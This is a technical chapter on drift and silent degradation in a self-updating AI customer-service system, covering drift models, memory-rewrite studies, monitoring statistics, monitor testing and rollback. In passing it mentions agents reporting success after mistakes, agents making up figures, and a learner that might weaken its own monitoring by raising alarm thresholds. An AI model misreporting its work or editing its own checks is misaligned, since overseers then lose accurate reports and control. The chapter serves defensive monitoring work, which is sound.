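An acceptance gate compares each update with the version before it, so it doesn't measure how far the system has moved since launch. Suppose every update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point and changes the result on 22 percent of tickets. Detecting that loss in a single update would take about 35,000 test tickets. After twenty such updates, accuracy would be 10 points lower, and the gate could detect that with 600 tickets if it compared the latest version with the first.

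A gate that requires a clear gain lets few such losses through, but behavior it doesn't test can still drift. The help desk's gate might test facts, refunds and refusals, but not the share of complaints that agents settle with a voucher. If that share was 30 percent at launch, any update that passes the gate can shift it a little.

### How small shifts add up

Let x(t) be the departure from the launch value after t cycles, here in percentage points. A simple model of drift extends the correction loop without delay:

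x(t + 1) = (1 − k) × x(t) + b + ε(t)

Here k is the gain, b is a constant bias, and ε(t) is a random shift with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

With no return and no bias, independent shifts partly cancel, and the typical departure after n cycles is σ√n. At σ = 1, that is 10 points after 100 nights, so the voucher share would end up between 20 and 40 percent in about two thirds of cases. If each cycle also moves 10 percent of the way back to the launch value, the typical departure levels off at

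σ/√(1 − (1 − k)²) = 1/√0.19 ≈ 2.3 points

A bias causes more drift than random error because its shifts never cancel out. Customers like vouchers, so an agent that learns from their ratings might raise the voucher share by an extra 0.5 percentage points a night.

| Return to the launch value | Typical departure after 100 cycles, no bias | With a bias of 0.5 points per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 50 points too high, give or take 10 |
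| 10 percent per cycle | 2.3 points | 5 points too high, give or take 2.3 |
| Complete, every tenth cycle | 3.2 points just before a return | 5 points too high just before a return, give or take 3.2 |

Assuming that the nightly shifts are independent is optimistic, because the learner starts from its previous version and one night's shift may make a similar shift more likely the next night. If successive shifts have a correlation of 0.5, the typical departure after 100 cycles without a return is about 17 points instead of 10.

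Pulling values back toward their launch settings also removes useful changes. At 10 percent per cycle, about half of an improvement is gone after seven cycles unless the learner keeps finding it again. The builder should apply the pull only to behavior that should stay the same, such as the shop's generosity.

### A drift rate from a simulation

These calculations don't show how fast real agents drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) estimates the speed of drift, but only in a simulation of 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. It combines 12 measures, including how similarly the agents answer equivalent questions and which tools they choose, into a stability index between 0 and 1. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The simulated success rate was 50.6 percent in workflows that had drifted badly and 87.3 percent in stable ones.

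The figure of 73 interactions comes from the simulation's assumptions, not from a deployed system. The statistical tests show only that the simulated groups differ. The index covers windows of 50 interactions, and a quarter of the cases had crossed the threshold by interaction 52, almost as soon as the first window was full. An interaction in this model is not a learning cycle, so a builder can't convert the figure into a number of nights.

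The paper is more useful as a list of things to measure. The most effective single remedy in its simulation steers agents back toward a fixed reference by adding examples from their first interactions to their prompts, and it adds more examples as they drift further.

### What can serve as a fixed reference

A reference is fixed only if the learner can't change it. What it can be depends on which part of the system drifts.

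| Part | Fixed reference | How to return to it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Original tickets and the written policy, stored read-only | Rewrite a tenth of the notes each night from their original tickets, ignoring the current wording | Recent tickets already reflect any drift in the agents |
| Instructions | The launch version | Start again from it at intervals and reapply only the edits that still pass the gate | It becomes outdated when the shop's policy changes |
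| Model weights | The original weights and training data | Start each training run from the original weights, or penalise answers that differ from the original model's | Every run must teach the later lessons again, or the penalty holds back new ones |

When the shop's intentions change, a person should update the reference. If the learner did so, the reference would drift along with the system.

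### Rewriting a memory again and again

Another of Rath's remedies has agents summarise their own recent history every 50 turns. This halved the drift in the simulation, but experiments with real models show that summarising can also destroy a memory. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a case of what they call context collapse. A language model learning to use the AppWorld apps rewrote its entire store of strategies at every step. At step 60 the store held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite shrank the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored without any store. This is one case study, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens.

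The paper's own method, ACE, divides the store into short items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The model writes only the new items, and ordinary code merges them into the store and removes duplicates. On AppWorld, the average of two completion rates was 53.3 percent without learning. Full rewrites raised it only to 56.9 percent, while itemised edits raised it to 70.3 percent.

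Small edits don't make up for poor feedback. When ACE learned during two finance tests without seeing the right answers, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 78.5 percent on one and fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent on the other. With GPT-5.1, accuracy rose on both. Itemised edits also may not be the best method. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports better results than ACE with fewer tokens, but its system also revises its own procedure for writing the memory, and that procedure can drift too.

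Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated memory updates on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model went through them one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated a store of general lessons after each. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6 percent of the puzzles. (According to the abstract, the model failed on 54 percent, but in the main text 54 percent is the share it still solved.) When the model instead drew its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

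In ten repeats of the experiment with 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5 percent without a memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. The model had solved every puzzle at least once without a memory, so the choice of puzzles favours that score, but it can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

Newer models also got worse when they had full control of their own memory.

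| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score in such a series is partly luck, so the table probably exaggerates the decline. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished above its starting point. But two of the four models ended up worse than with no memory, and one finished where it started.

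Zhang, Lin and colleagues give three reasons for the decline: the model groups cases that don't belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fits its lessons too closely to a narrow set of cases. At the help desk, "Offer a replacement if the carrier confirms the damage" could become "Offer a replacement for damaged goods" and then "Offer replacements early", even though each version looks like a fair summary of the one before it.

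Keeping the original records is a good protection against drift. With one model on AppWorld, the agent completed 66 percent of tasks without a memory and 73 percent with the logs of past tasks in its prompt. ACE reached 76 percent when it learned from right answers, but only 65 percent without those answers. In the puzzle tests, agents that could keep raw cases were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn every case into a general lesson. Logs grow without limit, though, so a help desk with 600 tickets a day can't put them all in a prompt. It can store them and link each note to the tickets it was based on.

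### Tests of nightly consolidation

Rewriting a model's memory on a schedule can preserve facts well, at least for a short time. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model read the day's transcript and added, updated or merged items in its memory. After the last night it answered 76 percent of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14 percent when a memory of the same size held just the most recent messages. Facts from the first days were no harder to recall than later ones.

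Zou tested one model on three conversation histories, and the size limit never forced the software to delete a whole item. A smaller memory or a longer run might do worse. The questions were also mainly about facts, which a model can copy from one version to the next, whereas the puzzle experiments required general rules. This may be why the results differ, but neither study tested it.

Zou also altered some of the messages before each rewrite. When 40 percent of them contained text from *Moby-Dick*, recall didn't change on average, because the model left that text out. When 40 percent contained plausible wrong details or messages from earlier days, recall fell to 60 percent. Even when another message still had the right answer, the agent answered only 40 percent of those questions correctly. The help desk's learner is therefore more likely to store a reply agent's believable mistake about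 the return period than obvious nonsense.

Other designs limit how much a nightly job can change. *MindMemOS* (2026) gathers the memories related to recent additions, resolves conflicts and duplicates among them, and records where each merged memory came from. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests exploring a probation period in which new memories stay in a separate store until they pass quality checks, but it doesn't test the idea.

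### Training on the system's own output

A learner that changes model weights can also drift if it trains on text the system wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare cases in the original data, and their output later degrades more broadly. They called this model collapse.

Suppose each new model trains on 600 sample tickets written by its predecessor, and one in 200 of the original tickets concerns a product recall. A sample contains three recall tickets on average, but has a 5 percent chance of containing none. If each model reproduces the proportions of its sample exactly, recalls have about a 60 percent chance of disappearing within ten generations, after which they cannot reappear in later samples.

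Gerstgrasser and colleagues qualified this result in 2024, finding that collapse occurred when generated data replaced the original data, but not when the generated data was added to it. In the example, keeping the 600 original tickets in every training set prevents the recall tickets from vanishing, although their share shrinks as generated tickets accumulate. This doesn't remove errors in the generated tickets, so those still have to pass a check before training.

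### Models that edit their own prompts

A learner adds less drift if it stops when it has nothing useful to change. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested whether models do this. Each of six models started with an empty system prompt and could read it, draft a new one, test the draft in conversations, and either adopt it or declare itself finished. In each run, the model was given one of three instructions, which were to create a better version of itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. Each model had three runs per instruction, for 54 runs in total, normally with a limit of 20 versions per run.

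Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, usually after one to three versions. GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. Across all the models, runs finished more often when there was no assigned goal (15 of 18) than when the goal was to improve (7 of 18).

Stroganov then checked whether the changes in the improvement runs were improvements. He took a question the model had used to test a new prompt and generated one fresh answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which, then judged them again in the opposite order. He counted a verdict only if both judgements agreed.

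| Model | Runs it declared finished | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

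Most of the Claude models' wins came from comparisons of their first prompt with an empty one. They made only three later changes in these runs. Of the six comparisons of those changes, two came out better, two worse and two had no consistent verdict. The audit therefore shows that the Claude models soon stopped revising their prompts, but not that they were good at revising them.

GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 to 2,400 words, yet its judge often preferred the old prompt's shorter answers. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward. None of the 631 notes the models wrote about their changes mentioned chance as a possible explanation for a difference between two versions.

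The GPT-4o result is weak evidence because all 20 of its verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places. A judge that chose at random between equal answers would flip only about half the time, so GPT-4o probably chose by position. The audit therefore can't show whether GPT-4o's edits had any effect. Many probably had little, since version 50 of the prompt kept the structure of version 49 and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

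Stroganov also found that words for honesty, clarity and curiosity were common in all six models' prompts and survived even the longest run. The study didn't test whether the models behaved more or less honestly, and its only measure of behaviour was the audit. The models also had no real tasks to learn from. Three runs per instruction are too few for precise rates, and newer models have replaced all six, so a builder can't assume that a current Claude model will stop or that a current GPT model won't.

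### Stopping from outside

The decision to stop should therefore not depend on which model the learner uses. A model upgrade could otherwise turn a learner that changes the memory once a month into one that changes it every night. If random shifts are the only problem, 16 changes in 100 nights produce a typical departure of 4 points instead of 10. For the help desk, ordinary code could apply these rules:

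1. Start the learner only when the analyser has recorded enough new failures with a common cause, such as five, since the last accepted change. On other nights, keep the current version.
2. Tell the learner that "no change" is a complete answer. Record it as a successful run, so that the scheduler doesn't retry it.
3. Close a case after a fixed number of rejected drafts, such as three, until new failures arrive.
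4. Compare every candidate with the launch version as well as the current one, and pause learning if the total loss exceeds a fixed limit.
5. Track a few qualities that the gate doesn't test, such as the share of complaints settled with vouchers, and pause learning if one of them moves too far from its launch value.

Under the first rule, the shop gives up small improvements that no failure would have prompted, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for less drift.

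## Detecting silent degradation

The rules for pausing the learner depend on measurements, and a self-updating system can get much worse while its own measurements still look good. Most of the help desk's quality data comes from the agents or from the analyser, which may run on the same model. An agent that has learned a wrong return period answers fluently, gives every customer the same answer and closes the ticket. Agents also tend to report success after a mistake, as they did after most duplicate operations in Li's tests.

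### Steady answers, falling accuracy

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether measures of answer quality give warning when accuracy falls. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each worked through 30 conversations of 100 turns. In every turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with one exact answer, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. The model saw either the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, or only the new turn and a program's correct summary of the current state.

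With the whole conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. It fell even in conversations where the questions stayed easy. With the summary, the models still got 82 to 86 percent of those easy questions right. The summary both shortens the text and removes old mistakes, so it's unclear from this comparison which of the two helped. In a separate experiment with 48 short maths problems, just keeping GPT-4o-mini's earlier replies in view lowered its success rate from 90 to 69 percent.

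Şenol tracked several quality measures for GPT-4o-mini over the long conversations.

| Measure | What it captures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Agreement between repeated answers to the same question | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Absence of contradictions between one step and the next | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Similar wording in repeated answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |

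Accuracy is the only one of these measures that a deployed system can't calculate, because that requires knowing the right answers. Stability rose as the model failed. Consistency briefly rose while accuracy was halving, and fell only long after most of the accuracy was gone. A model working from a wrong state can still reason coherently and give the same wrong answer each time.

Şenol then fed the measures to five standard detectors. No signal met the criteria for an early warning, which were to alarm before accuracy visibly fell, keep false alarms rare, and do both across models. In conversations with the correct summary, where only planned increases in difficulty lowered accuracy, a rule based on coherence alarmed in 11 of 18 cases with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma. But where the difficulty never changed, it also alarmed in 6 of 12 conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

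Part of the problem was too little data. In simulations, a single 100-turn conversation could reliably reveal a fall only if it was about 50 percentage points or more. Pooling six conversations lowered that threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. The models tested are also older and fairly small, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. A builder therefore can't assume that current agents collapse within 20 turns, but should still count correct outcomes across many tickets rather than rely on how steady the answers look.

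### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Good outside tests can miss a decline too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some Claude models answer worse in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August.

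On 25 August, a wrong setting made models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler fault that could discard the most likely word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed, but the workaround had also been masking the compiler fault.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the scores were noisy. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems,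 where routing errors can show up.

In a similar episode in spring 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that the three product changes responsible each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the service developers use to call the models directly.

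Willison (2026) quotes the explanation of one change, made on 26 March, that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Testing the model with single questions would not have revealed this, so the help desk's tests should run the whole system, including its memory and scheduled jobs.

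People made all these changes, so the cases don't show how often a learner causes such faults. In both episodes, though, user complaints prompted the investigation. The help desk can't rely on complaints if its typical fault is overpaying customers.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each of them can look healthy during some kind of decline.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
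|---|---|---|
| Score on the reference set | Lost ability on known tasks | New kinds of ticket, and faults that occur only in live operation |
| Audited live outcomes | Wrong results for real customers | Rare faults, and mistakes the auditors share |
| Rate of corrections | A sudden wave of faults | An analyser that has stopped finding faults |
| Reversed corrections | Jobs that undo one another, or a corrector that spoils right answers | Wrong corrections that nobody challenges |
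| Memory size and turnover | A collapsed, bloated or constantly rewritten memory | One changed word in an important note |
| Agreement between agents | Confusion, or conflicting notes | An error that all the agents share |
| Cost per ticket, including refunds | Loops, and growing generosity | Errors that cost nothing, or save money |
| Jobs that did not run | Crashes and scheduling faults | A job that ran but did nothing useful |

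For several of these measures, a rise or a fall can be either good or bad. Fewer corrections may mean that replies have improved or that the analyser is missing errors, and more agreement may mean that the agents are right or that a false note has reached all of them. With the refund note in force, the help desk's customer ratings would go up and its agents would agree. Only the audits and the amount paid out per ticket would point to a problem.

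For the audits, ordinary code should pick tickets at random from all closed tickets, not just those the analyser flagged. The employee who grades a ticket shouldn't see the analyser's verdict first.

### How many graded tasks a test needs

Suppose employees grade 20 tickets a day and the share of right outcomes falls from 90 to 85 percent. The builder has to choose how often the test may raise a false alarm when nothing has changed (here 5 percent of the time) and how often it should detect the real fall (here 80 percent, called the power). The number of tasks is then

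n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

p₀ is the accuracy before the fall and p₁ the accuracy after it. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90 to 85 percent, the formula gives ((0.494 + 0.301)/0.05)², or about 252 tasks, which takes 13 days. Şenol derives the same limit for a monitor that averages recent outcomes. Detecting a fall to 80 percent takes only about 70 tasks, but detecting a fall to 89 percent takes about 5,700.

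An average over all tickets hides faults that affect only a few of them. If a fault like the early routing error affected only 0.8 percent of tickets but made every one of their answers wrong, accuracy would fall from 90 to 89.3 percent, and detecting the drop would take about 11,000 graded tickets. Separate figures for each category can help. If refunds make up a tenth of the tickets and their accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, detecting the drop takes about 670 graded tickets using the overall average, but only 13 graded refund tickets using the refund figure. But testing ten categories, each at the 5 percent level, gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

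Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A builder who runs a 5 percent test on fresh data every night for 30 nights has a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm. If the nightly samples overlap, the chance is lower but still far above 5 percent.

The reference set can detect smaller changes than live audits because the builder can compare the launch version with the current one task by task, as at the acceptance gate. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) treats each task on which the two versions differ as a coin toss. Suppose that, in a set of 600 tasks, the current version fails 21 that the launch version solved and solves 9 that the launch version failed. If the coin were fair, the current version would lose at least 21 of the 30 tosses only about 2 percent of the time. Comparing the two overall scores as if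 they came from separate samples would give about 13 percent, and the builder might dismiss the decline as chance.

Some answers change even when nothing is wrong. When Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3 percent of its results flipped between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8 percent flipped, but accuracy stayed the same. On 600 tasks, that means roughly 8 to 17 harmless flips, so a builder shouldn't base an alarm only on the number of changed answers.

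They also suggest saving money by dropping tasks whose results never flip. In one benchmark, almost half the tasks gave the same result in ten slightly randomised runs. Without those tasks, the test still caught 86 to 89 percent of the flips caused by two ways of compressing the model. This works because compression mostly affects borderline answers. But a false note can make an agent fail a task it always solved before, so the help desk should keep its easy tasks.

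### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Instead of running a new test every night, the monitor can keep a running score that rises with failures and falls with successes. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this. For a fall from 90 to 85 percent it works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each failure, add ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405, because failures are 1.5 times as likely after the fall as before it.
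3. After each success, add ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057, because successes are slightly less likely after the fall.
4. If the score is below 0, set it to 0.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, such as 5.

About seven successes cancel one failure, so the score tends to rise when more than 12 percent of tasks fail. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would push the score far into the negative and delay the alarm when performance later declined.

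| Threshold | Average time to detect the fall | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 tasks, or 8 days | 1,500 tasks, or 2.5 months |
| 4 | 250 tasks, or 12 days | 4,600 tasks, or 7.5 months |
| 5 | 330 tasks, or 16 days | 13,000 tasks, or 1.8 years |
| 6 | 410 tasks, or 20 days | 36,000 tasks, or 5 years |

The table is based on 20 graded tasks a day and an approximation by the statistician Abraham Wald. The approximation leaves out how far the score jumps past the threshold, so the true times are somewhat longer. At a threshold of 5, the test detects a sudden fall to 50 percent after about 30 tasks and a fall to 87.5 percent after about 1,000.

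The result also depends on starting with the correct normal accuracy. If the help desk's normal accuracy is 89 percent rather than the assumed 90, a threshold of 5 produces a false alarm about every 3,600 tasks, or twice a year. The builder should therefore grade several hundred tickets before setting up the test.

### Tests that allow constant looking

The monitor can also handle repeated checks by betting, as the betting gate does for proposed updates. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each failure and by 0.944 after each success. The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM's steps. If accuracy is still 90 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the gate's limit also applies, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

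This works well if the decline is present from the start, when the stake takes about 245 tasks to reach 20. But after 1,000 tasks at normal accuracy the stake has typically shrunk so much that the same decline takes about 1,100 tasks to detect. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by adding a fresh stake before every observation:

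M ← (M + 1) × multiplier

A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, but this rule sets a minimum for the average time until it does. Without a decline, the average of M grows by one per task, so M takes at least 13,000 tasks on average to reach 13,000.

The guarantee also holds if the monitor changes what it bets on based on past observations. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the incoming texts. In one test, they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention the atmosphere from 52 to 88 percent. The model soon generated a question about whether a review mentions the atmosphere, and its monitor detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The method estimates what is normal from a separate set of examples. In their experiments, 30 examples were enough, but the proof covers only the limit of a very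 large set.

They also applied it to clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change sooner than the fixed ones, but many doctors said the update had improved the notes. This kind of monitor detects changes whether or not they make things worse, and the help desk's learner is supposed to change things. The shop could use the monitor to help decide which tickets to audit, but the alarm should depend on graded failures.

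These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion article without experiments, argues that this is rarely true of deployed language models, because users react to earlier answers and feedback affects later ones. At the help desk, tickets handled on the same day also share the same notes. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation of just 0.05, the number of graded tickets needed rises from 252 to about 490. Xie recommends tests designed for dependent data and adds that an alarm may invalidate the old calibration, so the builder may have to measure normal behaviour again before restarting the monitor.

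### When "normal" moves

A monitor that recalculates its baseline every night can miss a slow decline. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.2 points a day and the monitor compares each day with the average of the previous seven. That average is centered four days earlier, so the gap is always 0.8 points, which looks like noise. After 50 days accuracy has fallen by 10 points, but the gap is still 0.8. The decline would be obvious if the monitor compared each day with accuracy at launch.

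Şenol's detectors had an extreme version of this problem. They were supposed to learn normal behaviour from conversations of constant difficulty, but accuracy collapsed in those too. As a result, in most settings no threshold for accuracy kept false alarms below 5 percent.

A fixed baseline can instead raise false alarms. If the shop starts selling furniture, tickets may become harder and accuracy may fall even though the agents are as good as before. Xie cites work on control charts for groups of agents, which finds that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn. The help desk can distinguish harder tickets from worse agents by also running the launch version on the audited tickets, without letting it send or pay anything. If both versions do worse, the tickets have changed, but if only the current version does, the learner has probably caused the decline.

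Running a silent copy on the launch model roughly doubles the cost of the audited tickets, and it stops working if the provider withdraws that model. Some tickets also depend on how the customer reacts to the first reply, and customers never see the silent copy's replies. When a new baseline is necessary, the old one should stay on the chart beside it.

### Measured performance of agent monitors

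*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several ways of catching failures while an agent works. A statistical monitor, trained on healthy runs, raised an alarm when an agent's text, confidence or tool calls looked abnormal. Simple code checks recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results and could also confirm that the agent had made every required call. In a separate test, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a judge.

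The last column applies these rates to the help desk's 600 daily replies, of which 60 are wrong.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Healthy cases flagged | Real faults among the day's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% | 32 of 124 |
| Language model judge | 55% | 5% | 33 of 61 |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 | 36 of 36 |
| Totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 | 58 of 58 |

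Three out of four flags from the statistical monitor would be false, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. The code checks did far better. In 120 later runs, they caught 93 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. By a formula that Şenol uses, though, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent, which would mean wrongly flagging 25 right replies a day. The checks also work only where code can calculate the right answer, as it can for a refund but not for the tone of an apology.

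The judge and the statistical monitor missed different things, so using both is better than choosing one. The judge caught every agent that had strayed from its goal but only 18 percent of cases with corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same data. But none of the statistical monitors reliably caught slow changes of goal, which a nightly learner may cause.

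A monitor also has to be calibrated for the model it monitors. When Dubey calibrated one on Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, it did no better than chance and flagged 75 percent of healthy runs. It worked well after recalibration on Llama. Each model upgrade therefore calls for recalibration, using healthy examples from audited tickets, because otherwise the monitor may learn to treat a fault as normal. The experiments used small models and mostly simulated tools, so the percentages don't predict how a monitor would perform on a current system.

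Evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal degradation is weaker still. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a detector on the internal states of a small model. The detector ranked a degraded step above a healthy one 84 percent of the time, but they had only 35 examples with approximate labels, and they call the work a feasibility study.

### Testing the analyser and the monitor

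Nothing at the help desk checks the analyser's fault list, so the builder has to test the analyser with known faults. Each day, code outside the system could copy five closed tickets, put one fault in each, such as a missing refund, and add them to the analyser's input. The share of planted faults it flags is an estimate of the share of real faults it finds. If it flags 80 percent of the planted faults and 48 real ones, the true number of real faults is probably around 60. The code should also add copies without faults, because otherwise an analyser that flagged everything would pass.

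If the analyser catches all of the first 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86 percent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Dubey's monitors caught many planted failures but only one of three cases in which an agent made up figures on its own, and they ranked the natural failures no better than chance. The builder should therefore model the planted faults on real ones that audits have found, and treat the estimate of 60 as a minimum.

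The corrector must not pay real money or write to real customers because of planted tickets, and the learner must never read them. Code can remove them from the fault list before either job runs, using a register that no agent can read.

The monitor needs testing too, because a lack of alarms may mean either that all is well or that the monitor isn't working. One of Şenol's detectors never raised an alarm because its code lacked part of a formula. Another setup couldn't raise one before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. Before relying on a monitor, the builder should run it on old data with an artificial decline added and confirm that it raises an alarm in time.

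While the system runs, the monitor sends a message after every completed check, and a separate service raises a missing-signal alarm if none arrives by a set time, such as 4 a.m. for the nightly check. The analyser, corrector and learner should send such messages too. Each message has to include evidence of work, such as the number of tickets read, the time of the newest one and the result on planted faults. Otherwise a job that read an empty file would look healthy. In Dubey's tests, an equally simple check, only for whether an agent's last step contained a real answer, caught all seven runs that had silently stopped early, which the statistical monitors had missed.

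The alarm service can also fail, so someone should hold back a message on purpose once a month and see whether the alarm arrives. The service is best run on separate equipment, with a different provider if possible.

### What the system must not be able to change

A learner that can edit its own monitoring may weaken it without any intention to deceive. If an alarm counts as a fault, the easiest repair is to raise the threshold. The system's agents should therefore have no write access to the following:

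- **The reference set and audit results.** Because the learner can't read them either, the shop's most reliable record of failures can't help it improve, at least until the builder retires a ticket from the set and releases it.
- **Thresholds and baselines.** A person has to change them when the business changes, and until that happens the monitor may raise unnecessary alarms.
- **Logs.** Ordinary code should write them to storage where agents can't alter or delete entries. They take up space and contain customers' data, so the shop also has to limit who can read them. As Anthropic found, such limits slow down an investigation.
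- **The monitor's own model.** It should stay on a fixed version, preferably from a different family than the agents' model, so that an upgrade doesn't change the judge and the judged at once. The shop pays for a second model and has to recheck its verdicts against audits whenever the provider retires a version.

The main drawback of the audits is probably the staff time they take. At five minutes per ticket, 20 audits a day take about an hour and 40 minutes. The shop could grade ten a day instead, but the average time to detect a fall from 90 to 85 percent would rise from 16 days to about 33, during which the learner could make 33 nightly updates.

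## Stopping, rolling back and calling a person

Because alarms come late and some are false, the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose a response costs the shop c euros a day and prevents a loss of L euros a day if the fault is real. It is worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above c/L. Pausing the learner might cost €10 a day in missed improvements and prevent €200 in losses, so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 5 percent. Closing the help desk might cost €3,000 a day and prevent €4,000 in losses, which raises the threshold to 75 percent.

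| Response | Evidence that justifies it | If nobody comes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop learning, keep serving | Any quality alarm, or a missing signal from the monitor | Safe for weeks, unless the current version contains the fault |
| Stop corrections as well | Many reversed corrections, chains that reach their cap, or an analyser that misses planted faults | Safe for a day or so, while wrongly refused customers wait for their money |
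| Return to the last good version | Audits or the reference set show that the current version does worse than an earlier one | Safe if the old version fits today's policy and data |
| Stop altogether | Payments outside fixed limits, altered logs, or no version that passes the tests | The agents do no further harm, but customers get no answers |

Operators can take away the refund agent's permission to pay while the reply agents keep answering, which is a milder step than closing the help desk.

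A stop also has to handle half-finished operations. After a crash, *Cordon*, the system that holds back outside effects until it has checked the whole task, uses its log to decide what to do with an unfinished task. It cancels the task if no commands had started. If commands had started and the log doesn't show how far they got, it leaves the task for a person.

Most resting states are safe only for a limited time, because customers whose payments stay unresolved may be waiting for money that never comes. The shop can gain some time by automatically notifying customers and extending their return periods by the length of the stop.

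### Restoring a version

What rollback can achieve depends on what the system changed.

| What changed | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tools, workflow | Load the earlier version | Everything the agents did under the later one |
| Model weights | Load the earlier weights | The same, and the system loses every later lesson in the weights |
| Memory | Remove the bad entry and whatever the learner derived from it | Fragments in notes that mix good and bad content |
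| Tickets and orders | Write the old value as a new version, if nobody has changed the record since | Decisions based on the wrong value |
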